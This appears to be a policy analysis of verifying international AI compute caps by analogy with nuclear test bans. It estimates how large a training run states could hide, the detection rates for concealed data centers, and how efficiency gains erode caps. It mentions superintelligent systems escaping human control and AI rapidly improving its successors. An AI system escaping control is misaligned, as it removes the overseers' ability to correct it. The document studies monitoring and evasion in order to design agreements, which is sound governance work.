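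| About 1,000,000 | Koopmanschap and Barten: rough ceiling from untraced chips | 3.5 × 10^27 |

The highest figure is 200 times the lowest, whereas in the nuclear case, expert committees with access to classified material differed by a factor of a few.

The million-chip ceiling resembles the 7 kt that the National Academy of Sciences committee calculated in 2002 and then rejected. Each step of the arithmetic is sound, but the result assumes that one state could own nearly all the untraced chips in the world, bring them together, power them and keep a very large workforce quiet. A more reasonable cautious limit for a large, capable state is 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the realistic figure may well be in the low tens of thousands. The largest run that such a state could hide would then be about 3.5 × 10^26 operations on the cautious estimate and around 10^26 on the realistic one. Both estimates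 are judgements based on much thinner evidence than the equivalent limits for Russian and Chinese tests.

On the cautious estimate, a hidden run could be 350 times the MIRI cap and 35 times the cap of Al Ramiah and colleagues. It would reach 10^27, the cap in the other two proposals, only if the state ran the chips for about 290 days. A high cap is therefore much easier to verify, as the 150 kt limit was in 1974, but it lets states openly conduct far larger runs.

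If an agreement successfully tracked new chips, the danger from hidden ones would shrink over time. Hidden sites could then contain only chips that a state had set aside before it signed, and AI chips typically last a few years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors would then need to search for hidden capacity only when states join. If tracking failed, or if the agreement let each side's known stock of chips keep growing, the danger could increase instead. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that if compute grows during a pause, other states have less and less time to respond to a secret advance.

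### The missing 90 percent figure

Nobody appears to have published a threshold for hidden data centers comparable to the 90 percent threshold for seismic detection. The estimates above use phrases such as "likely feasible" and "cannot be ruled out", which one reader could take to mean a 20 percent chance and another a 70 percent chance. They also tend to describe what monitors can find, whereas a cheat would want to know the smaller size that gives it a 90 percent chance of escaping detection.

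The closest thing to a measured detection rate comes from a test of software that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. They acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure relies on this single analysis. No one was trying to hide these sites, and recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than finding one in a country. A perfect score on a small sample is also weak evidence. A tester would need 29 successes without a miss to be 95 percent confident that a method finds at least nine sites out of ten.

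Epoch AI's smuggling estimate relies on an assumed detection rate. Epoch AI assumes in its main text that journalists and investigators had uncovered between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. The middle value of about 25 percent draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI says the evidence does not allow a confident choice within the range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the size of China's total stock of compute as an unanswered question, and without that total nobody can calculate what share of it is undetected.

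The size of a hidden run is easier to estimate for chips in declared data centers, where a state might train a forbidden model and call it something else. Shavit proposes that chips automatically save occasional copies of the weights they are working on, and that inspectors examine a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 1 percent of a state's declared chips, a random sample of 230 would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it used 0.1 percent, the sample would have to be about 2,300. This calculation is a true counterpart to the seismic figure, because inspectors can choose the probability they want and work out how many chips to examine. But it assumes that inspectors can recognize the forbidden run from any chip in the sample that was used for it. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around technical safeguards of this kind until researchers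 have made substantial progress on them.

Baker and colleagues reason that a monitoring system is roughly as good as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the least guarded route. Good sampling of declared chips would therefore do little for the overall figure if hidden sites remained hard to find. To find hidden sites, they rely mainly on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, and they describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

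Combining methods should help. Three independent methods that each had a 50 percent chance of finding a site would together have an 88 percent chance. But the methods are probably not independent, because a small site is harder to find by several methods at once. It uses less power, needs less cooling, employs fewer people who might talk and leaves fewer records.

A real 90 percent figure would need trials in which search teams looked for sites of known size without being told where they were. The organizers would have to count false alarms as well as misses, since a method that flagged every warehouse would miss no sites. They would need separate results for each size of site and each country, as seismic monitoring has different thresholds for Iran and Novaya Zemlya. In some trials, the host government would have to do its best to defeat the search, because the effect of deliberate concealment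 is the largest unknown. AI monitoring has no equivalent of even the two decoupled nuclear tests.

An agreement could generate some of this evidence. When states declared their data centers, as the MIRI draft would require within 120 days, each government could compare the declarations with the list it had already compiled from outside. The share of declared sites it had missed at each size would give a first detection curve. Soviet archives gave Western seismologists a similar check on their record at Semipalatinsk. The curve would probably overstate the monitors' ability to detect hidden sites, because it would include only sites whose owners were willing to reveal them.

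## Working out what a hidden training run would gain

The nuclear argument relies on a gap between the tests a state might hide, which are just under 1 kt, and the tests of several kilotons it would need to develop new strategic weapons. AI would have an equivalent gap if the models that mattered took much more computing than a state could hide. A large, capable state could realistically hide a run of around 10^26 operations, or 3.5 × 10^26 on the cautious estimate. By late 2026 at least one company was training some of the world's strongest models with less than that.

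### What the strongest models take to train

Most of the Claude models that the American company Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, many of the models used "considerably less", and the totals cover both stages of training. A model first learns to predict text, which is called pretraining. Developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

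Other estimates are higher. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had just put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more, and used a figure of 3 × 10^26 for one of them, Claude Fable 5.0. Sacks and Nesov can only estimate operations that Anthropic can count, but Nesov's reading of "most" is fair. A frontier model in late 2026 probably took from a little under 10^26 to 10^27 operations.

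Another developer might need more compute. The Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. If training methods become six times as efficient each year, a state whose methods were a year behind would need 6 × 10^26 operations to match a run of 10^26, exceeding even the cautious limit.

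A hidden project would also need chips for experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their computing, and its example company uses 64 percent of it for research and development to make models more capable. If the hidden project used half its chip time for experiments, the largest run it could complete in the same period would fall by half, to about 1.7 × 10^26 on the cautious estimate.

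These obstacles could keep a cheat from training the strongest models for a while. They are much weaker protection than the nuclear gap, because each is a factor of 2 to 10 and the computing needed to train a given model keeps falling.

### How quickly the requirement falls

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single capability score for each model, then related the scores to training compute:

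capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Three families of Llama models, each trained with one set of methods, gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6.

At that pace, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, 2.8 × 10^24 in two years and 4.6 × 10^23 in three. If a significant model needs T operations today and a state can hide a run of H, the time until the state can train that model in secret is:

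years = ln(T/H) / ln 6

The formula counts how many times T has to shrink sixfold to reach H.

| Operations needed today | Hideable run of 1.7 × 10^25 (one cluster of 5,000 H100s) | Hideable run of 10^26 (realistic) | Hideable run of 3.5 × 10^26 (cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1.0 years | Already hideable | Already hideable |
| 3 × 10^26 | 1.6 years | 0.6 years | Already hideable |
| 10^27 | 2.3 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |

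Even in the most reassuring cell of the table, monitors have little more than two years. If nuclear weapons followed the same rule, a design that needed a 5 kt test would need a test of less than 1 kt 11 months later, and the National Academies' argument would have been out of date before it was published.

By the same calculation, a legal cap stays useful for only a limited time. After 2.6 years, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take less than 10^24, the cap in the MIRI draft, and a state could train it openly without breaking the agreement. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, recommends that any compute threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, advises regulators to use thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced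 models rather than to track a fixed level of capability over time. That approach suits a law meant to supervise whichever models are most advanced, but not an agreement meant to prevent a particular capability.

### How firm the sixfold estimate is

The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, which is wide mainly because the Llama families give different values of k. The Llama 3.1 models imply a gain of about 20-fold a year and the Llama 2 models about 4-fold. When they looked only at models with the best methods for their date, whether or not those models were the most capable, the central estimate rose to 9-fold a year.

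Earlier work found slower progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or by a factor of about 2.8 a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could account for a 3,360-fold improvement over the same period, or a factor of 2.1 a year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time for a tenfold gap to close |
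|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, to 2023 | 2.1 times | 3.1 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, to 2023 | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 times | 1.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, best methods | 9 times | 1.0 years |

The estimates differ partly because the older ones measure how well models predict text, while the 2025 one measures test scores, which later stages of training also raise. Test scores are the better guide to what a hidden model could do. The rates differ by a factor of about four, but at any of them a tenfold gap would close in one to about three years, well before the end of an agreement meant to last a decade.

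### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho and colleagues assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, and say they lack the data to test this. If the assumption is wrong, a cheat confined to small runs would benefit less from progress than the formula implies. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had fitted models to historical data and judged any effect of scale on these savings negligible, but *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) criticized earlier estimates for not accounting for it.

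Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption experimentally. They removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. They then trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the design transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

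Extrapolating from these results, they attributed 88 percent of the progress they could explain (measured on a logarithmic scale) to the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefits of both changes grow with scale. They estimated the total gain since 2012 at perhaps 20-fold for runs of 10^16 operations, compared with 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22.

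This offers little reassurance about the runs a state could hide. A hidden run of 10^26 operations would be more than 7,000 times as large as the biggest run in that comparison, so it would get the full benefit of every method in the study. The small developers who miss out work at a scale far below anything a treaty would restrict. The experiments also used tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so they are weak evidence about which future methods will help only above 10^26 operations.

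Davidson works through a related example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). Suppose a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model. The new methods seem to be about 3.3 times as efficient, but at the 2025 scale they might have been only 2.5 times as efficient, because some of their advantage came from the larger run. Davidson is asking whether AI could rapidly improve itself on a fixed stock of chips. He thinks the correction for scale is small, since companies probably measure progress every few months and compute grows little in between. A cheat with a fixed stock of hidden chips is in a similar position, so the correction for a hidden run may also be small.

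Over a longer period, a slowdown in efficiency gains at smaller scales could add up. Suppose the gain is sixfold in the first year, fourfold in the second and threefold in the third. (These numbers are also invented.) After three years, a model that took 10^26 operations would take 1.4 × 10^24, instead of the 4.6 × 10^23 it would take with steady sixfold gains. Steady gains would have reached 1.4 × 10^24 seven months earlier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better methods stop helping once a developer lacks the compute to exploit them. A hidden project of fixed size would then hit a ceiling. Nobody has shown where such a ceiling lies, so an agreement could not safely count on its being below 10^26.

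### Progress when governments restrict research

An agreement could also slow the decay directly. The MIRI draft would restrict research into better algorithms for this reason. If the yearly gain fell from sixfold to twofold, a tenfold gap would last 3.3 years instead of 1.3.

A cap on training runs might slow progress even without limits on research. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers limited to small experiments may never discover its value. Larsen and Dean estimate that if AI companies limited capabilities research to 15 percent of their computing from January 2027, this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They consider that too short to be enough on its own.

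Two things could work against this. McCandlish expects that as AI takes over more of the research into algorithms, progress may speed up even if training runs do not get much larger, IT之家 reported. The restrictions would also mainly affect people who choose to comply, because researchers need far fewer chips to look for better methods than to train a frontier model, and they can carry a discovery out of a laboratory in their memory. Monitors who struggle to find a cluster of 1,000 chips would probably struggle more to find a team working on algorithms.

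Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, by contrast, developers publish their advances. As backslashN summarizes the reasoning, this was supposed to be safe because monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit the advances. If 10^26 operations are enough to train a frontier model, some clusters that monitors might miss are also large enough, and a cheat might lack only the advances, which publication provides.

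### Capability from outside the main run

A developer can add to a modest training run in several ways, some of which use little compute, whereas a nuclear designer who conducts a 300-ton test gets only the data that a 300-ton explosion produces.

Further training after pretraining has produced large gains. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The effect is larger in OpenAI's models. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, lists GPT-4o at 127, o1 at 142.5 and o3 at 149, all with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining but scored only 137. Better pretraining thus added about 10 points to GPT-4o's score, while further training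 added 22. Anthropic tested the models under varying conditions, so small differences may mean little, but those conditions can't easily explain the 12-point gap between o3 and GPT-4.5.

Ho and colleagues' formula can roughly convert such gains into training compute. On their scale, the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.22 when it had plenty of time to reason. Dividing the difference by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 11, so the improvement was as large as they would expect from 11 times as much training compute. Replacing 0.168 with the k of individual Llama families gives factors from 8 to 30. The factor of 11 is close to an estimate by Ho and Berg, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

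The sixfold yearly gain probably includes part of this factor already, so multiplying the two would count that part twice. Further training also uses compute, which Anthropic counts in its totals. But these results show that a cap on pretraining alone would miss a great deal.

Part of the gain comes from letting a model compute for longer each time someone uses it. Erben and colleagues list this as one reason the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. A hidden project would have to do this extra reasoning on the same chips it had used for training, so a small site could give a few hard problems a lot of time or many easy ones a little. The gain is therefore larger for a state that needs a few excellent answers than for one that needs thousands of copies of a model at work.

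Developers can also improve a model by training it on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists this as one of three ways for a laboratory with little compute to catch up, along with copying other laboratories' innovations and improving methods or data faster than they do. Its example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. A state could probably hide a run as large as DeepSeek-V3's. Ho and colleagues left models trained in this way out of their estimate because the compute used in such a model's own run understates the total compute behind it. A cheat could gain capability this way only from a model that already exists, so the method is better for catching up than for getting ahead.

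Starting from published weights saves even more, because the developer skips pretraining and only has to modify the model. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that capabilities are spreading into models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which people can increasingly run on cheap hardware, and that some campaigns of societal harm need only modest compute. This weakens any agreement based on large runs, but it also reduces what a hidden run would gain. A state that can download a dangerous model has no need to train one in secret, just as a state with enough nuclear material can build a simple fission bomb without testing.

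### Small runs as a guide to larger ones

A small training run is a better guide to a large one than a 1 kt test is to a full-yield weapon. Developers train a series of small models, plot loss against compute and extend the curve to larger runs. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. With a few hidden runs far below any cap, a state could compare methods, choose the best one and be ready to use it at full scale if the agreement collapsed.

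Such forecasts can fail in two ways. A method whose benefits grow with scale may do worse in small experiments than one it would beat at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues warn. Specific abilities may also appear suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which scored close to zero on arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations and improved sharply above that. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way the tests score answers, but a state that needs a working ability would care about the jump whatever its cause.

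These failures make a small hidden run less useful than a perfect rehearsal, but it is still more useful than a small nuclear test. The curve usually continues smoothly as runs get larger, while a nuclear weapon has stages that either work or do not.

### The case that a small run stays behind

The main counter-argument comes from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, which separates two effects of better efficiency. Under the access effect, more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. Under the performance effect, every developer can get more from the compute it already has. A developer with a very large budget therefore reaches a new capability first, and by the time a developer with a moderate budget reaches it, the leader has considerably better capabilities.

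Suppose the leaders train with 10^27 operations, a hidden project uses 10^26, and both use the same methods. If those methods become six times more efficient each year, the hidden project is always 1.3 years behind. It will eventually train a model as good as today's best, but by then the rest of the world will have had one that good for more than a year. If the leaders also add chips, the lag gets longer.

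The delay is valuable if others use it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that careful development at the frontier may give people time to prepare defenses before a capability spreads. A hidden model that finds software flaws does less damage if a stronger model has already found them and engineers have fixed them. The National Research Council applied a similar standard in 2012 when it asked whether the United States could respond to what a country might gain by cheating.

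But a lead protects only against dangers that a better model can offset. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a stronger model elsewhere might speed up the search for a vaccine without preventing the first attack. For such a capability, when a hidden run can first produce it matters more than how far the run lags behind the frontier.

### When an agreement holds the frontier still

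Pilz and colleagues assume that the developers with the most compute keep using it, but many of the proposed agreements would stop them. If complying states kept their runs below 10^24 operations, a cheat with a hidden run of 3.5 × 10^26 would have 350 times as much compute as anyone else. The cheat would then be the large investor in the 2023 argument, and the performance effect would favor it. If progress is sixfold a year, 350 times as much compute is equivalent to a lead of 3.3 years.

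Complying states would still have the models they trained before the cap, so a cheat would first have to match those. Suppose the best of them took 10^27 operations and a hidden project can manage 3.5 × 10^26. If methods keep improving sixfold a year, the project matches that model after seven months. After two years it can train a model that would take 1.3 × 10^28 operations with today's methods, about 13 times the old record. If methods improve only twofold a year, the project needs 18 months to match the old model, and after two years it is ahead by a factor of just 1.4.

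Restricting research therefore has a larger benefit than one would expect from the size of the runs alone. A hidden project spends much of its time catching up with existing models if research is restricted, but otherwise it soon passes them, and complying states have nothing better to respond with.

A high cap gives states less reason to hide a training run. If an agreement licensed runs of up to 10^27 operations, a state could carry out larger runs openly than in secret, and the main gain from hiding one would be escaping the conditions of the license. But a high cap also lets frontier AI advance, which the strictest proposals aim to prevent.

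Plan A tries to let the frontier advance slowly enough to be safe but fast enough to stay ahead of unmonitored computing. A commenter replying to backslashN concluded from Anthropic's figures that hidden projects are easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long. That follows if the figures surprised the planners, which depends on how much compute they had assumed a dangerous model would need. Nesov replied more cautiously that the effect on agreements "depends on the compute necessary for the more dangerous capabilities to show up", and nobody has measured how much that is.

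### Who would gain most

Russia and China are better able than other states to hide nuclear tests, but they would gain less from them.

That pattern does not carry over well to AI. The states best able to hide a large training run, chiefly the United States and China, have the most chips, the most engineers and the largest number of ordinary data centers among which to hide another. They would also gain a great deal from a hidden run, largely because of the same skills that help them hide it. A state with the best methods gets the most capability from each operation in the run, and it already has the laboratories, data and companies to put a better model to use.

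A state would gain little from a hidden training run only if more capability no longer mattered. That may be true of some tasks, since a model that has already found every flaw in a program cannot find more. But there is little sign of a general ceiling comparable to the point at which a nuclear arsenal can already destroy its target. If frontier capabilities were frozen, the first state to go further might also use its model to improve the next one, an advantage that a hidden nuclear test does not give.

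States with few chips are closer to the nuclear pattern. They would have trouble assembling a run of 10^26 operations, hidden or not, and Gundlach and colleagues found that developers with less compute benefit less from new methods. A small hidden run would mostly help such a state catch up, which it could often do more cheaply by downloading a published model. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, expect falling costs to let more groups reproduce existing capabilities in any case. If the danger lies in a fixed capability that small models can reach, those states and groups matter most, and a monitor looking for large clusters would miss their runs.

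## Comparing hidden training under an agreement with having no agreement

A hidden training run could greatly benefit a state, but an agreement that misses some runs might still be better than none. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences committee compared no treaty, a treaty that everyone obeys and a treaty with hidden tests. For AI, the result of this comparison depends on the agreement's purpose. Some proposals aim to stop any state from gaining a decisive lead, while others aim to stop anyone from building a system above a certain level of danger.

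| Situation | If the aim is to prevent a decisive lead | If the aim is to prevent any dangerous system |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | States race openly. Leads may be short, or one may become permanent. | Several developers approach the danger level, and the least careful may reach it first. |
| Agreement strictly kept | No state gets ahead by training above the cap. | No dangerous system appears while the cap stays below the danger level. |
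| Agreement with hidden runs | A hidden run matters if its model overtakes the others before they can respond. | One hidden run above the danger level defeats the agreement. |

Without an agreement, leads in AI have been short. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A strict cap on training compute could allow a lead of years, because a developer that cheated could use far more compute than those that complied. If poorly monitored, an agreement meant to prevent decisive leads could therefore produce a bigger lead than having no agreement. Hidden nuclear tests don't carry this risk, because a test too small to develop a new strategic weapon remains too small even if every other state stops testing.

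The open race could also end badly if the leader's AI began to improve its successors faster than anyone could follow. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about how hard agreements would be to verify. For a fair comparison, the assumptions about what happens without an agreement have to be equally pessimistic.

### Agreements against a decisive lead

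Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set size and let each other monitor those runs. Both can keep developing AI, but each gets warning of what the other is doing. Daley thinks this suits states that expect any lead to be temporary. A state that expects its lead to last has little reason to join, because warning would mainly help its rival.

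Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want monitors to detect a violation before the violator gains "any meaningful unauthorized advantage". This resembles Nitze's standard for missiles, that the other side must discover a violation in time to respond.

Suppose a hidden model puts a state nine months ahead, and its rivals discover the model after three months and need another four to match it. The state then has an advantage for seven months. That may be long enough to break into a rival's computer networks, but it is rarely long enough to design, build and deploy a new weapon.

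*International security*, a paper from OpenAI, suggests how a short lead could be decisive. It lists "capability thresholds that flip deterrence dynamics" among the features of AI most likely to matter, and gives the example of AI making progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. A state that could locate its rival's missile submarines might hope to destroy them before they could retaliate. It would still have to build and deploy the sensors, which would give the rival some time.

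The AI Futures Project expects a hidden project to remain well behind. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that it would have about a thirtieth of the computing the leading laboratories had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the best legal models for its research, because monitors would watch how people used them. At the sixfold rate, the thirtyfold gap in computing amounts to 1.9 years, which is how far behind the project would be if the open developers kept going and how long it would take to catch up if they stopped.

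### Agreements against any dangerous system

The MIRI draft has the stricter aim. Scher and colleagues write that the creation of superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once" and compare a single case outside the agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange. They fear that people would lose control of such a system, so the state that built it could be among the victims.

The size of the cheating state's military gain then doesn't matter. Hidden runs are tolerable if every run that a state could hide falls below the danger level, but a single run above it may be enough to cause the disaster that the agreement exists to prevent. Nobody knows where the danger level is, which is why the MIRI researchers set their cap so low.

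Monitors also have less time. Daley points out that discovering a prohibited run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". If monitors have a 10 percent chance of finding a site in any 100 days, a 100-day run will finish unnoticed nine times out of ten, unless they already found the site during construction.

Even so, an agreement that a single run can defeat may be safer than no agreement. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. Suppose that is the risk without an agreement, and that a secret project, with less outside scrutiny, has a 25 percent chance of causing extinction if it reaches superintelligence. The agreement is then safer as long as the chance of a secret project reaching superintelligence is below 40 percent, since 25 percent of 40 percent is 10 percent. The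 25 percent is invented, and the calculation leaves out what happens after the agreement ends. But supporters of such an agreement have to argue, as this calculation does, that it lowers the risk, because they cannot argue that the violations it misses would be harmless.

The MIRI researchers accept that world leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

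Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, combines the two aims. The plan would fail if a hidden project reached superintelligence before 2040, but its main protection is to keep open projects ahead of hidden ones, which is a strategy for preventing a decisive lead.

### Whether complying states would stay secure

The nuclear argument depends on the United States being able to keep its weapons reliable without testing. The AI argument likewise depends on states that obey an agreement being able to stay secure, whatever a cheater trains.

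Complying states would have far more chips than a state that cheated. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post and discussion, the AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing if it began a year before the deal and the United States enforced its policies well, leaving the rest of the world with about 70 to 1,000 times as much. The median estimate for the diverted computing is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, well above the cautious limit of 100,000 for a state today, but the scenario has many more chips in the world than there are now. The estimate also does not allow for the chance of detection. The project's members disagreed about hidden projects and say they remain very uncertain.

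Complying states could use these reserves for defense by running many more copies of the models they already had, for example to find and repair software flaws before a cheat exploited them. They could also resume training if they discovered a violation. A run that takes 100 days on 100,000 hidden chips would take about 10 days on a million declared chips, if the work divides efficiently. Preparing the data and methods would take longer, especially if the research teams had broken up during a long pause.

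Tom Davidson calls the reserves "dry tinder" because developers could quickly turn them to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Plan A, describes a safeguard that would destroy computers built after the deal was signed if the deal broke down. Each side would hold the switch that disables its rival's computers, or the computers would sit in third countries. This makes openly abandoning the deal less tempting, but it could also deprive complying states of their newest chips just after they discovered cheating, while the cheater's hidden chips survived.

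The premise could also fail if AI progresses quickly. Scher and colleagues think that AI systems doing most of the work of improving AI might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. Rivals who needed half a year to respond might then face a more capable system than the one they had discovered. The AI Futures Project says hidden projects are much more worrying if a deal starts after this process is well under way.

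Copying makes a response harder too, because complying states could disable the data center that trained a model but could not be sure of finding every copy. A cheater might also steal the complying states' best model and improve it, benefiting from the work they did to stay ahead.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defenses would be enough. They argue that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, are cheap to carry out and very hard to defend against. Even where defense eventually wins, attackers may be able to strike before defenders have repaired everything. And if a cheat lost control of a superintelligent system, complying states could not rely on deterrence, because the cheat could no longer stop the system.

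The premise is therefore plausible for an agreement meant to prevent decisive leads, provided that complying states keep usable reserves and discover violations within weeks or months. It is much less plausible for an agreement meant to prevent dangerous systems, whose supporters want it because they expect every defense to fail.

### A cap of 10^25, judged twice

Suppose states agree to ban training runs above 10^25 operations. The best existing model took 10^27, and complying states keep it. Assume a model becomes dangerous at the capability level that would take 10^28 operations with the methods available at signing, a figure invented for this example. A cheater can hide a run of up to 10^26 operations on the realistic estimate, or 3.5 × 10^26 on the cautious one. Assume also that this limit stays fixed and that everyone has the same methods.

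The table converts each run into the number of operations that would produce an equally capable model with the methods available at signing.

| | At signing | Two years later, sixfold gains a year | Two years later, twofold gains a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest legal run | 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Hidden run, realistic | 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Hidden run, cautious | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 1.4 × 10^27 |

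At signing, the monitoring is good enough for either purpose. Even the larger hidden run would produce a model well behind the best existing one and far below the danger level.

Two years later, after sixfold gains, a hidden run would beat the best existing model on either estimate. An agreement meant to prevent decisive leads might still succeed. If complying states had a million H100s, they could repeat a run of 10^26 operations in about three days of computing, so most of their delay would come from discovering the violation and preparing to train. Whether an agreement meant to prevent dangerous systems would succeed depends on the size of the hidden run. The run in the realistic estimate would reach 36 percent of the danger level, while the run in the cautious estimate would pass that level after about 22 months.

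If limits on research had held the gains to twofold a year, neither hidden run would be near the danger level after two years. The smaller run would pass it after 6.6 years and the larger after 4.8.

Inspectors could confirm throughout that every declared run had stayed below 10^25 operations. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying compliance with a technical limit does not show that the limit achieves its policy aim.

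### Remedies when the gap narrows

Lowering the cap is the simplest remedy. To keep legal models in the example no more capable than at signing, the parties would have to cut the cap to about 2.8 × 10^23 operations within two years. This would burden ordinary developers. The MIRI draft requires anyone training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations to submit their code and data for review and wait for approval from American and Chinese inspectors. It allows exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, but a falling cap would affect more companies and universities each year. Lowering the cap would also not shrink a hidden run, because a state already breaking the rules can ignore the new limit.

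Regular reviews would help the cap keep up. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a survey of treaty proposals, describes a plan by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil for the parties to meet at least once a year to review the cap. With sixfold gains each year, negotiators could allow for the time between meetings by setting the cap at a sixth of the level they considered safe. Developers would find it hard to plan, since next year's cap might rule out a model they had already budgeted for.

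A review can also end in deadlock. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto approval. A cap that fell automatically unless the parties agreed to hold it would keep up with technical progress better. Neither approach can adjust for a sudden advance before it happens. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress at the rate of the time.

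Accounting for chips reduces what a cheat can hide. The MIRI draft would require states to update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The summary of Plan A estimates that verification would add only 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. Confidentiality may be a bigger problem than cost. Daley warns that records of chip use could reveal how quickly a state can mobilize its computing, or how often a laboratory runs experiments.

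Better methods erode the benefit of the accounting, however good it is. At the sixfold rate, they make up for a tenfold cut in the number of hidden chips in about 1.3 years. Hidden chips would wear out too slowly to offset this progress. If a fifth of the original stock failed each year, 60 percent would remain after two years, but with methods 36 times as efficient, the remaining chips could do the work of about 22 times the original stock. To offset two years of progress in the example, monitors would have to cut the realistic hidden run to what about 800 H100s can do in 100 days, and they could not count on finding a site that small. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest adding programs that encourage whistleblowers, who could expose a site that satellites would miss.

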